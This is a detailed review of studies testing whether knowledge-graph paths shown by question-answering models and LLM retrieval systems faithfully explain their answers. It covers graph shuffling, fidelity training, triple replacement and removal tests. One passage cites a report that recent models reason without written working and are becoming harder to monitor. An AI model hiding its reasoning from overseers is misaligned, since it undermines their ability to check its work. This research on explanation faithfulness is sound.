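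In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for substitute weights one prediction at a time, although a real model learns its weights together with everything else. When Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute the first. But they conceded that on some datasets, models did about as well when every word had the same weight, so the learned weights could explain little there.

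Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention can carry real information, but it gives limited support to path explanations from fused models. Attention over paths describes only how the model built its graph vector, so even a perfect description would leave out the text vector. Chan and colleagues add that training includes no explicit supervision on which parts of the graph the attention mechanism should use. Developers could adapt Wiegreffe and Pinter's check by giving every path the same weight and seeing whether the answers change.

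Aglionby and Teufel recommend replacing attention with a method designed for faithfulness, such as GraphMask, which learns which edges it can mask. But methods that select part of a graph need testing too. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) examined several on a synthetic graph and two citation networks. To be faithful, the selected part must at least give the same output as the whole graph, and they found that existing methods usually don't guarantee this. GNNExplainer, for example, looks for the part that makes the predicted label as probable as possible. If a model gave "cave" a probability of 0.55, GNNExplainer might return a few triples that give it 0.95, making the model seem much more certain than it was.

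### Another question's graph

To measure how much the graph encoder contributes, Aglionby and Teufel shuffled the graphs so that each question got one retrieved for a different question. The fungus question, for example, might get facts about magazines and bookstores. If the model relied mostly on the graph encoder, its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

They ran the test on the original models and on two modified versions. One version removes the text vector from the final scorer. The other also freezes the text encoder, RoBERTa-large, so that it can't learn the task. Without such training, the encoder's vectors gave accuracy only just above guessing. Each figure in the table is the average percentage of correct answers over ten random seeds.

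| Model | CommonsenseQA, right graph | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, right graph | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| MHGRN | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| QA-GNN, no direct text route | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| MHGRN, no direct text route | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
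| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

The wrong graph barely lowered the original models' accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN answered about seven fewer of the 1,241 questions correctly, and MHGRN about eight fewer. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did slightly better with the wrong graph, though its runs varied by about three points. None of the four differences is statistically significant. The spread between runs suggests that the experiment could have missed a true benefit from the right graph of up to about 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA, so the right graph may help, but only slightly.

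Aglionby and Teufel conclude that the graph encoder has "minimal influence on the final answer choice". This slightly overstates the result, because they trained separate models on the shuffled graphs. A model given irrelevant facts throughout training is likely to learn to ignore them. Its accuracy shows that a model can manage without the right graph, but a model trained on the right graph may still use it.

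Raman and colleagues froze their models before corrupting the graph. Their version of MHGRN lost 3.8 points on CommonsenseQA when they swapped the relations, whereas Aglionby and Teufel's lost 0.6 when retrained with the wrong graphs. Raman and colleagues also used a weaker text encoder, so the graph probably contributed more to their model's answers. But the results are compatible, because a trained model can depend on its graph for some answers even if another model could have learnt to get those answers from the text.

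So the shuffling test supports claims about the architecture better than claims about any particular answer. It shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the model used the graph. To test whether a trained model relied on the path to "cave", a developer would have to change that path without changing the model.

### Closing the routes

With the text's direct route removed, QA-GNN still got 60.68% on CommonsenseQA with the wrong graph, about 40 points above guessing. The retrieved facts were about something else, so the answers must have come through the text node inside the graph encoder. When Aglionby and Teufel also froze the text encoder, accuracy with the wrong graph fell to 19.50%. Accuracy with the right graph was 30.46%, so the graph clearly made a difference at that point.

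On CommonsenseQA, removing the direct route was enough to bring MHGRN's accuracy with the wrong graph down to the level of guessing. The results are less clear on OpenBookQA, where MHGRN averaged 31.96% with the wrong graph and no direct route, and 36.00% when the text encoder was frozen as well. Aglionby and Teufel suggest that freezing removed some noise from training, but the standard deviations between runs were 13 and 10 points, so chance is enough to explain the rise. Both averages are above the 25% expected from guessing. Some runs evidently found a way to use the text through the path weights, or picked up some other cue that doesn't depend on relevant facts.

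Aglionby and Teufel give the level of guessing as 25% for both datasets, but it is 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. This error affects their reading of MHGRN's result on CommonsenseQA with the right graph and no direct text route, which they find surprisingly "near chance". The score of 24.66% is nearly five points above guessing, or about 58 extra questions, which is too many to put down to luck. The graph alone was therefore a weak source of answers but still of some use.

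They also propose that explanations are more faithful the closer accuracy with the wrong graph is to chance. By this measure alone, a model that guessed at random would get a top score, so the gap in accuracy between the right graph and the wrong one has to count too. By that standard, the frozen QA-GNN does best, with gaps of 11 points on CommonsenseQA and 15 on OpenBookQA.

A large gap shows that the graph as a whole influences the answers, but it doesn't test the choice of path. The triple with the most attention might still contribute nothing. Aglionby and Teufel acknowledge that their test is a proxy and could make their conclusions too strong or too weak.

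### What it costs

Forcing the models to rely on the graph made them much less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, the frozen QA-GNN kept about a fifth of its original lead over guessing, and MHGRN kept less than a tenth. Both kept about 40% of their lead on OpenBookQA. Few people would use a system that gets 30% of five-option questions right, even if its explanations accurately reflected how it reached its answers.

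The modified models also do not explain the original ones. If the frozen QA-GNN relies on a path to pick "cave", that path does not show why the original QA-GNN picks "cave", because the original has different parameters and a text encoder that has learnt the task. A developer who wants better explanations than the original's doubtful ones therefore has to replace an accurate system with a poor one.

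Aglionby and Teufel leave open how to avoid this choice. They suggest that future models should use text roughly as MHGRN does, to judge which facts are relevant, and they expect closer mixing of text and graph to make explanations worse. They also suspect that the retrieved graphs contain too little useful information, which is plausible for CommonsenseQA because of how its creators chose the incorrect answer options.

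Freezing the text model may also work less well now than it did in 2022. It removed QA-GNN's text route because untuned RoBERTa-large vectors contained very little information about the answers. Recent language models can answer many of these questions without fine-tuning, so a frozen one might still pass the answer to the graph encoder.

### Training the two parts to agree

In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023; revised in 2024 with three more authors), Zhai and Zubiaga proposed a way to keep the accuracy. They keep the text encoder and train the model to give the same answers with and without it. They argue that if the graph encoder alone reaches the same answers as the full model, it can serve as an interpretable stand-in.

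They measure this with a score they call *fidelity*. For each question, they compare the full model's answer with its answer when they mask the text vector:

fidelity = questions with the same answer both times / all questions

Their training method, LKDA, adds a penalty for disagreement. Let P be the probabilities that the full model gives to the options, Q the probabilities with the text masked, and A the average of the two. The penalty is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*,

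JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, A) + ½ KL(Q, A)

where KL(P, A) is the sum over the options of p × log(p / a). The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. The training loss combines it with the usual cross-entropy terms, which penalize the model for giving the correct answer a low probability.

Suppose a question has only two options, and the full model gives "cave" a probability of 0.9 and "basement" 0.1. If the masked model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both versions pick "cave", so the question counts as a match, and the divergence is 0.06. If the masked model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, it picks "basement", so the question no longer counts as a match, and the divergence rises to 0.15. Training that reduces the divergence therefore tends to raise fidelity.

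They tested QA-GNN, MHGRN and GreaseLM, a later model that mixes text and graph more thoroughly than QA-GNN. The table gives fidelity on the test questions, in percent.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, ordinary training | CommonsenseQA, LKDA | OpenBookQA, ordinary training | OpenBookQA, LKDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 | 98.7 | 45.5 | 98.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 | 98.0 | 62.7 | 99.6 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 | 95.0 | 73.0 | 97.4 |

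The paper's text gives QA-GNN's starting point on CommonsenseQA as 75.7%, but the table gives 39.8%. The lower figure is probably right, because the table also reports a rise of 58.9 points, which fits only 39.8%. The higher figure also appears in the earlier version, where Zhai and Zubiaga used it to suggest that QA-GNN's graph encoder represented the full model better than the others did. With 39.8%, QA-GNN has the lowest fidelity of the three.

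Their comparison with Aglionby and Teufel's frozen models has a more serious problem. They list fidelity scores of 24.5% to 45.6% for these models, which makes freezing look much worse than LKDA. But after rounding, six of the eight scores match the *accuracy* figures that Aglionby and Teufel published. The comparison therefore seems to be between the frozen models' accuracy and LKDA's fidelity.

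LKDA also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, by 9.6 points to 80.0% for QA-GNN and by 10.8 points to 82.4% for GreaseLM. The LKDA paper reports consistent improvements on CommonsenseQA too. Without the text vector, the ordinary models did far worse (GreaseLM lost 39.7 points on the CommonsenseQA development questions), whereas the LKDA models lost little or improved slightly. On the face of it, LKDA resolves the dilemma that Aglionby and Teufel described.

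### Does agreement show that the graph was used?

High fidelity after LKDA is not very surprising, since the training penalizes nearly the same disagreement that fidelity measures. A score of 98.7% shows that the training worked as intended, but whether it made explanations more faithful depends on how the two versions came to agree.

Judging by accuracy, QA-GNN's answers with and without the text masked may have agreed for the wrong reason. If QA-GNN gets 80.0% of OpenBookQA questions right and gives the same answer on 98.0% with the text masked, the masked version must get at least 78.0% right. Aglionby and Teufel's QA-GNN got 40.7% when it could neither use the text directly nor train its text encoder. Both teams used ConceptNet, and a new training loss can't add facts to it. The loss might help a graph encoder make better use of the same facts, but it is unlikely to have nearly doubled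 the number of right answers.

More likely, the text still reached the graph encoder. Zhai and Zubiaga describe the text encoder as "fully detached", but the earlier version of their paper describes text and graph as also interacting inside the masked copy. If only the final scorer loses the text vector, QA-GNN's text node remains. Training with LKDA would then make that node the main route for the text encoder's answer, because sending the answer through it is an easy way to make the two versions agree. Aglionby and Teufel had tried to close this same route.

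An example in the earlier version would fit this account. It shows the attention weights between the text node and the entities for one question. After ordinary training, every entity has a weight of about 0.17, so the weights hardly distinguish between them. After alignment, the most likely answer has the largest weight, and unrelated entities have weights about ten times smaller. Zhai and Zubiaga present this as a clearer explanation, but we would also expect a strong link from the question's text to the answer if the text encoder had picked the answer and passed it on. In that case, the weights would show which entity the model chose, which is already clear from its answer, but little about why.

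Aglionby and Teufel's test could help settle the matter. If an LKDA model kept most of its accuracy when given another question's graph, its answers would have to come from the text. If its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, that would support LKDA much more strongly than the fidelity scores do.

Even if the masking removes all the text and the graph encoder reaches 98.7% of the answers by itself, the full model might still take its answer from the text. Changing the graph would then change the masked model's answer but not the full model's. Fidelity also concerns the graph as a whole rather than the single path displayed. A graph encoder that counts links could agree with the full model on every question, and deleting the displayed path might not change either model's answer.

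### Removing nodes by attention

In their other experiment, Zhai and Zubiaga tested parts of the graph by removing graph nodes from QA-GNN and GreaseLM step by step on CommonsenseQA. They started with the nodes that had the most attention in the last layer of the graph encoder, and plotted accuracy against the share removed. If the nodes with the most attention are the ones the model uses, accuracy should fall quickly.

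Accuracy did fall faster in the LKDA models. With a tenth of the graph removed, ordinary QA-GNN was nearly as accurate as before, while the LKDA version's accuracy had dropped by around 10%. Zhai and Zubiaga take the steeper fall as a sign of more faithful explanations.

However, they also removed nodes from the LKDA models at random, and accuracy still fell much faster than in the ordinary models. Much of the steeper fall therefore has nothing to do with which nodes attention picked. It shows that the LKDA models depend more on their graph encoders, but they could be relying partly on text that passes through those encoders.

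The fairer comparison is between removing the nodes with the most attention and removing random nodes from the same model. *MEGAN* (2022), which introduces a graph network that produces explanations, similarly compares the effect of removing an explanation with the average effect of removing ten random selections of the same size in some of its tests. If removing the top tenth of nodes by attention lowered accuracy by 10 points and removing a random tenth lowered it by 7, only the 3-point difference would count in favour of attention.

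In Zhai and Zubiaga's plots, removal by attention consistently did more damage than random removal. This is the best evidence in the paper that attention in an LKDA model reflects something about what the model uses. The revision clearly improves on the earlier version, which had no random baseline. But the plots don't include random removal from the ordinary models, so they can't show that LKDA made attention a better guide to what the model uses.

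The result is also limited evidence about paths, because the node with the most attention in the printed example is the answer itself. Removing the "cave" node could easily change a model's decision about "cave", but this would not show that the model followed the link from "fungus" or from "geological feature". A test of path explanations would have to keep both ends of the path and remove the links between them. It would then have to compare the number of individual answers that changed with the number that changed when another path of the same length was removed.

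### Better graphs and human explanations

In his doctoral thesis, *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering* (2025), Aglionby continued to work on the model's architecture and also tried to improve the graphs. He chose which facts to give the model by scoring them on whether they appeared in explanations of comparable questions. Graphs built this way gave up to 39% higher accuracy than graphs built the standard way. Some of the accuracy lost by relying on the graph may therefore come from poor retrieval, which developers can improve without restoring the text encoder's shortcut to the answer.

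He also built a cleaner graph of about 14,000 edges from WorldTree, a set of explanations for school science questions. The graph has 2.7 times fewer redundant concepts than a popular commonsense graph, and it might help with gaps such as the missing "geological feature" triple in the fungus question.

The thesis then compares faithful explanations from two models with short explanations that people built from facts. The average normalized *graph edit distance* between them was 0.81. This measure counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another, and is 0 for identical graphs. Aglionby concludes that models use different facts than people do. If so, making explanations more faithful could make them less convincing, and a developer who judged the change by user ratings might well reverse it.

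The distance of 0.81 between the models' explanations and people's is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two people's explanations would be. The annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were necessary (kappa 0.34), so two people would probably also produce rather different graphs for the same question. The gap between models and people may be real, but some of the distance reflects disagreement among the people.

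## Changing the graph facts given to large language models

Large language models bring their own knowledge to a question, and nobody can switch it off the way Aglionby and Teufel froze a text encoder. *GRACE*, a test of how models use graph facts, uses the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" to illustrate the problem. (This GRACE, from November 2026, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that checks reasoning step by step.) Given the path "Paris, capital of, France; France, currency, euro", a model will probably answer "the euro", but it would probably give the same answer without the path, because it learnt about France in training.

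Researchers can test whether the model used the path by keeping the question fixed and changing the facts in the prompt. They can remove, replace or add facts, and each change can reveal something different.

| Change to the facts | If the answer is still "euro" | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "France, currency, euro" | The model didn't need the triple, but may have used it | The triple mattered, or the gap made the model decline to answer |
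| Change "euro" to "French franc" in that triple | The triple didn't decide the answer | If the new answer is "French franc", the model probably followed the triple |
| Add "France, former currency, French franc" | The model told the two relations apart, or ignored the graph | The extra fact misled the model |

Replacement usually gives the clearest evidence that a model relies on the triple, because the model is unlikely to produce the false answer from memory. (The franc is an imperfect choice, since France used it until 2002.) But a model that follows a triple when it contradicts memory may still answer from memory when the two agree, as they do in most real uses.

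### The right facts, the wrong facts or none

Arquimedes Canedo tried several of these changes in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (September 2026). He used 125 questions about Wikidata entities, each with a database query that retrieves the answer. The triples that the query passes through are the *answer path*. He added true facts about nearby entities to each path to make a graph of 50 triples, and put the graph in the prompt. He ran 16 experiments, with 30,841 trials in total, on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

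Of the two main prompts, the *strict* one instructs the model to use only the supplied facts and to list the triples behind its answer. The *permissive* one also lets the model use knowledge from its training. The scores below are F1 values for the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Facts in the prompt | Permissive prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own graph | 0.627 | 0.579 |
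| Another question's graph | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |

The 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo did not run the permissive prompt without facts, so small differences between 0.299 and the other two figures in that column may be due to the prompt's wording.

With the permissive prompt, the models kept more than a third of their score when given facts about something else. Nearly all of the remaining score came from memory. With the wrong graph, F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those it could not.

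This split is useful for judging explanations. If a model can't answer a question without the graph, a correct answer depends on the facts in the prompt, and a path taken from those facts is plausibly the basis for it. But the models earned at least partial credit on 77 of the 125 questions with no graph, so a path shown with one of those answers could easily be unnecessary.

The models also differed in how they handled useless facts. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the wrong graph and 0.334 with none, so it evidently fell back on what it had learned in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong graph. A developer who tests one model's reliance on its graph therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

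Under the strict prompt, F1 falls from 0.579 to 0.005, which could reflect almost complete dependence on the graph or the models' obedience to the instruction. F1 also falls to 0.035 when there are no facts, because the models decline to answer as instructed. A model might remember that France uses the euro but say so only if the prompt contains a triple that supports it. If we removed the triple, the model would decline, even though its answer had come from memory. This experiment can't distinguish a model that treats the triple as permission to answer from one that reads the answer off the graph.

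Canedo also treats the difference between the two prompts as unmeasurable with his scoring program, because the better prompt changes with how the program reads the answers. The strict prompt fixes the format of the answer, and the permissive one leaves it open, so the program needed a fallback method to read some of the free-form answers. With the fallback, the permissive prompt did better by 0.045, and without it the strict prompt did better by 0.039. Both differences were statistically significant.

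### Where the useful facts were

In another experiment, with four of the six models, Canedo kept the answer path in the prompt and replaced the other triples with ones from an unrelated question, keeping the total at 50. The answer path averages 23 triples, so about half of the prompt became irrelevant. F1 changed by 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to 0.031.

The result was much the same on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without the graph (a change of 0.015, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.066), which suggests that they were not simply ignoring the graph and answering from memory. Since replacing the whole graph had been so damaging, the useful information must have been mostly in the answer path. This is better evidence that paths matter than the small and inconsistent effects in fused models.

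However, a path of 23 triples is far longer than the two or three that a system would show a user. It is probably this long because many of the questions have several answers and the query matches triples for each of them. Canedo removed this set only as a whole, so his results don't show whether any single triple in it made a difference.

### A comparison that Canedo withdrew

Canedo's original comparison changed two things at once. Models given the correct graph got the strict prompt, which did not allow them to use their memory, while models without a graph got the third prompt, which did. F1 was lower with the graph, by 0.082 on three-hop questions and 0.338 on four-hop questions. He first took this as a sign that graph facts interfere with longer reasoning, but the ban on using memory could also have lowered the scores.

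When both conditions used the strict prompt, adding the graph raised F1 by 0.809 on one-hop questions, 0.521 on two-hop, 0.268 on three-hop and 0.147 on four-hop. The four-hop result is inconclusive because there were only 12 questions of that type. Canedo retracted the earlier finding.

The corrected comparison is fair, but it shows little about how much models rely on the graph in ordinary use, because the models without a graph were not allowed to answer from their training. Comparing the permissive prompt with and without the graph would be more useful for explanations, and Canedo lists this as future work.

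The question set limits what anyone can conclude about longer paths. All the one- and two-hop questions come from one dataset, LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones from another, QALD-10, so a difference between short and long paths may be due to the datasets. The "correct" graph also often lacks the answer. It contained all the answers for every one-hop question, but for only 4 of the 11 four-hop questions. The graph for "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" had facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

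Finally, the questions are about entities that probably appeared in the models' training data. With a company's private graph, the models would presumably answer fewer questions from memory, and the path would matter more.

### Asking the model which triples it used

Under the strict prompt, the model must follow its answer with a list of evidence, where each line is a supplied fact "that you used". Canedo scores this self-report by the share of quoted triples that match a triple in the prompt. The score, which he calls "evidence faithfulness", averaged 0.85 across models and formats.

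The score is a good check for invented facts, but it doesn't measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A model could answer from its training data that France uses the euro, then quote "Paris, capital of, France" and get the full score. Any other triple in the prompt would score the same, even one that isn't about France.

When Canedo replaced the facts around the answer path with irrelevant ones, the evidence score fell from 0.914 to 0.888, and he says that the models quoted irrelevant triples somewhat more often. He seems to overlook that quoting these triples would not lower the score by his definition, because they were in the prompt. The fall suggests instead that the models more often quoted triples that were not in the prompt.

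The order of the output matters too. A list the model writes after its answer can't have influenced the answer, though the model may have considered the same facts beforehand. When Canedo had the models quote their evidence first, the evidence score rose by 0.028, but answer F1 fell by 0.021. Of the seven formats he used to write out the graph, the one with the highest answer F1 (0.589) had the lowest evidence score (0.796).

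Even accurate quotes may leave out much of the reasoning, because recent models can solve hard problems without writing any of it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes GPT-6 Astra solving, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

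Instead of asking the model, one can look at its attention. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, did this for GraphRAG, the common name for systems that retrieve graph facts and put them in a prompt. They gave two models with about 7 billion parameters one-hop questions about films, each with about 20 triples that included the shortest path to the answer. For each answer, they averaged over the model's layers, its attention heads and the words of the answer:

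path reliance = attention to the path − attention to everything else

The two shares sum to 1, so the median of 0.727 means about 86% of the attention went to the path. But this figure barely helped predict which answers were wrong. Its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, was 0.55 for Llama 2 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 0.50.

A second measure was based on how closely the model's internal vectors for the answer resembled those for the triples. It did better, with an AUC of 0.63 for both models. The two measures together reached 0.66 and 0.67. The full detector reached 0.83 and 0.85, but only with the help of surface features such as answer length and the number of commas.

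Li, Han and colleagues conclude that relying too much on the shortest path is associated with wrong answers, but their breakdown is less consistent. Among answers that closely resembled the triples, those with more attention on the path were wrong more often (9.5% against 5.0%). Among the other answers, those with more attention on the path were wrong less often (10.9% against 22.2%). Because the researchers didn't change the path, their study can't show whether the answers depended on it. It does show that a model can direct most of its attention to the right path and still get the answer wrong.

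### Five versions of the same graph

*GRACE* is the most systematic of these experiments. It pairs each of 4,028 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 with five versions of its graph, giving 20,140 pairs in total. Each question has the same four options in all five versions: the true answer, a false replacement, one more wrong answer and "Insufficient information to answer". The versions differ only in the graph and in which response counts as correct.

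The table shows accuracy in percent for three systems that use the same language model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. The first always retrieves from the graph. RAPTOR organizes the facts into layers of summaries, and the FAICO-style retriever selects a connected part of the graph.

| Version of the graph | Right response to the Paris question | Always retrieves | RAPTOR | FAICO-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
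| Intact | Euro | 60.90 | 62.16 | 31.33 |
| Path cut | Insufficient information | 54.57 | 52.58 | 69.86 |
| Similar distractors added | Euro | 59.29 | 56.28 | 31.63 |
| Highly connected distractors added | Euro | 59.93 | 55.88 | 31.26 |
| Answer replaced | French franc | 42.38 | 40.47 | 19.71 |
| Average | | 55.41 | 53.48 | 36.76 |

Similar distractors are facts such as "France, former currency, French franc", and highly connected distractors link the path to entities such as Europe. Neither kind did much harm to the system that always retrieves, which fits Canedo's finding about irrelevant triples.

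For 54.57% of the questions, this system correctly said that the information was insufficient when the path was cut. In most of the other cases it presumably chose an answer that the remaining facts did not establish. But a high score on this version is not enough by itself, because a system that always abstained would get 100% on it and an average of 20%. The FAICO-style retriever had the best score with the path cut and by far the worst with the path intact, so it probably led the model to abstain too often.

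Replacing the correct answer in the graph with a false one is the best test of whether the system relies on the graph. The system gave the false answer for 42.38% of the questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing but still less than half. This score measures how often the system follows the graph, not how often it is correct, and users would normally prefer the correct answer. But if the system prints the path "Paris, capital of, France; France, currency, French franc" and answers "euro", the path is clearly not the reason for the answer.

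To show that an answer follows the graph, we would want the model to say "euro" with the intact graph and "French franc" with the altered one. The separate accuracies don't reveal how often both happened for the same question. The share can't be higher than 42.38%, and it could be as low as

60.90 + 42.38 − 100 = 3.28%

The true figure is probably well inside this range. Every question comes in all five versions, so anyone with the individual responses could count it exactly. That count would be more informative about explanations than any of the averages.

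Another result suggests that the graph was often unnecessary. A classifier was trained to predict, from the question alone, whether the model could answer without the graph. Using these predictions, the system skipped the graph for 68.42% of the questions. Accuracy with the intact graph fell only slightly, from 60.90% to 59.53%, but accuracy with the replaced answer fell from 42.38% to 32.72%. A developer who tested only with intact graphs would not have seen the larger drop.

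### Relevant facts may be insufficient

Removing "France, currency, euro" leaves the triple "Paris, capital of, France", which is still relevant to the question but doesn't include the currency needed to answer it. *GRACE* shows that this distinction between relevance and sufficiency matters in practice.

The method uses a small trained network that reads the question and the whole graph and scores each triple for relevance. It adds these scores to the prompt as notes beside the graph, leaving both the graph and the language model unchanged. An additional sufficiency check scores the graph as a whole and returns "insufficient information" if the score is below a threshold.

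| Version of the graph | Full graph only | With relevance notes | With notes and sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76 | 69.02 | 69.02 |
| Path cut | 55.41 | 47.39 | 67.85 |
| Similar distractors added | 62.14 | 66.63 | 60.10 |

The relevance notes helped whenever the graph still supported an answer. They also raised accuracy by 7.55 points when the answer was replaced, but accuracy fell by 8 points when the path was cut. The notes drew attention to the remaining relevant facts, which apparently encouraged the model to answer when it should have abstained. A system that selects its explanations by relevance could make the same mistake.

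The sufficiency check learns mainly from pairs of graphs, one intact and one with the path cut. If s_intact and s_cut are the scores for the two graphs and m is the margin by which the first should exceed the second, the penalty for a pair is

ln(1 + e^(m − s_intact + s_cut))

With a margin of 1, the penalty is 1.31 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the intact graph scores 3 higher. A similar penalty applies if the graph scores as highly for an unrelated question as for its own, which stops the network from learning only what a complete graph looks like.

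This training teaches the network to rank the intact graph first, but it doesn't set the threshold between enough and not enough, so that was chosen separately using 300 other questions.

Together, the notes and the check raised the average over all five versions from 57.17% to 62.78%. Most of the accuracy lost to the check was on graphs with similar distractors, where adding it lowered accuracy from 66.63% to 60.10%. The check can change a response only to "insufficient information", which is always wrong for these graphs, so the drop of 6.53 points means that it replaced about 263 right answers. It may also have replaced answers that were already wrong, so the total number of needless abstentions is at least that high. With the intact graph, the check replaced no right answers.

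The gain with cut paths is hard to interpret because about 99% of the cut graphs contain the words "Unknown entity", which the check may have learnt to recognize. If so, it is detecting how the paths were cut instead of whether the facts are sufficient. The benchmark's creators acknowledge this problem. Adding the same words to some intact graphs would be a simple test.

A reader can check whether the facts in a path are sufficient to establish the answer. If they aren't, the model must have got part of the answer from somewhere else, such as other facts in the prompt or its memory. Even if they are, the model may not have used them.

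### Removing one part at a time

The experiments described so far test systems as a whole, but some systems run a removal test on each answer to find the facts that mattered. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical questions. It finds the shortest path in a medical graph between the entities in the question, rewrites the path as text and gives it to a language model. It then removes one entity, relation or triple at a time and asks the question again. It treats the parts whose removal most often changes the answer as the most important. This takes about 20 calls to the model per question, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words from text.

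Their main example shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The question is about a baby with underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia), caused by too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), caused in turn by missing kidneys. Is this an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome? The path is

pulmonary hypoplasia → is risk factor for → persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn → has risk factor → oligohydramnios

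The model answered "an association". When the system removed the middle entity, or only the relation "has risk factor", the answer changed to "a sequence". But when the system removed the whole second triple, including that relation, the model still answered "an association".

If the effect came from losing the fact in that triple, removing the whole triple should have had at least as much effect as removing one piece. More likely, the incomplete statements left behind affected the model, much as a graph vector of zeros can.

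The system tells the user that the condition in the middle is "the most important condition for answering the question". But the right answer is "a sequence" (doctors call it the Potter sequence), so removing that condition corrected the answer. This is useful to a developer, but a user would probably think from the message that the condition supports the answer, even though nothing in the path favours any of the four options.

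Balanos and colleagues also compare the three kinds of removal, and found that removing a triple had the most impact in 57 of 128 examples from one medical dataset and in 23 of 37 from another. They don't report how often the answer changes when the model runs again with nothing removed, so some of the changes could be noise. They also don't check the explanations against other evidence of what the model used.

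XGRAG, from researchers at Deutsche Bank, measures how much the wording of the answer changes instead of whether the chosen option does. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, tested it on questions about stories and trivia, using graphs that a language model had extracted from the texts. The importance of a part p is

importance(p) = 1 − similarity(original answer, answer without p)

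The system then divides every score by the highest one for that question. If the new answer has a similarity of 0.5 to the original when "France" is removed and 0.9 when "Paris" is removed, their scores are 0.5 and 0.1. After the division, these become 1 and 0.2. But if the largest change is a trivial rewording with a similarity of 0.98, the part responsible also gets a final score of 1, so the user sees a "most important" fact even when no fact made a real difference.

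The paper reports a 14.81% improvement in explanation quality over RAG-Ex. This is a relative gain in F1, from 0.54 when RAG-Ex removed words to 0.62 when XGRAG removed entities. When XGRAG removed relations, which are closer to the triples in a path, its F1 was 0.52, against 0.34 when RAG-Ex removed sentences. The paper says that XGRAG did better on all measures in both comparisons, but in the second, RAG-Ex was ahead on two of the five. For example, 35% of the parts RAG-Ex ranked in its top tenth were correct, compared with 22% for XGRAG.

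The more important issue is that Li, Bladinieres and colleagues count a part of the graph as truly important if its text is similar enough to the model's original answer. So the F1 score measures whether the parts that change the answer when removed are also the parts that resemble the answer.

In the Paris question, the triple "Paris, capital of, France" is needed to reach the answer, "the euro", but is not very similar to it. "Germany, currency, euro" is more similar to the answer but irrelevant. If XGRAG correctly found that the model relied on the first triple and not on the second, it could still receive a lower score. The paper describes the standard as an approximation of human intuition about relevance, which makes it closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. It also lists the reliance on similarity as a limitation.

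### When two paths support the same answer

Removing one part at a time also fails when the graph contains the same information twice. Suppose the prompt includes "Paris, capital of, France" and two ways to get from France to the euro:

- Path A: France, currency, euro
- Path B: France, member of, eurozone; eurozone, currency, euro

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Paths in the prompt | Probability of "euro" | Fall from 0.95 |
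|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | – |
| B only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Removing either path alone makes almost no difference, so a method that removes only one at a time would make both seem unimportant. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.65, which shows that the answer depended on having at least one of them.

A fairer method averages each path's effect over the two orders in which we could add the paths. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.93. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.94 to 0.95. Its average effect is

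(0.63 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.33 for path B, and the two paths together account for the full 0.65. This average is called the *Shapley value*. It requires testing every combination of paths, 4 runs for two paths but 1,024 for ten, so in practice researchers would have to test a sample of the combinations.

Entities that appear under several names cause the same problem. XGRAG merges names such as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch" before it removes anything, since otherwise facts about the watch could remain in the model's input under another name. On the story of Goldilocks, leaving out this step lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.41. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from one story, and the F1 has the weakness described above. Merging names wouldn't help with paths A and B, which state different facts.

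The model's memory acts as another path to the euro, and deleting facts from the prompt doesn't remove it. If the model gave "euro" a probability of 0.94 with both paths removed, every removal would seem to make little difference, even if the model normally takes the answer from the graph. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to change "euro" to another currency in both paths and see which currency the model names.
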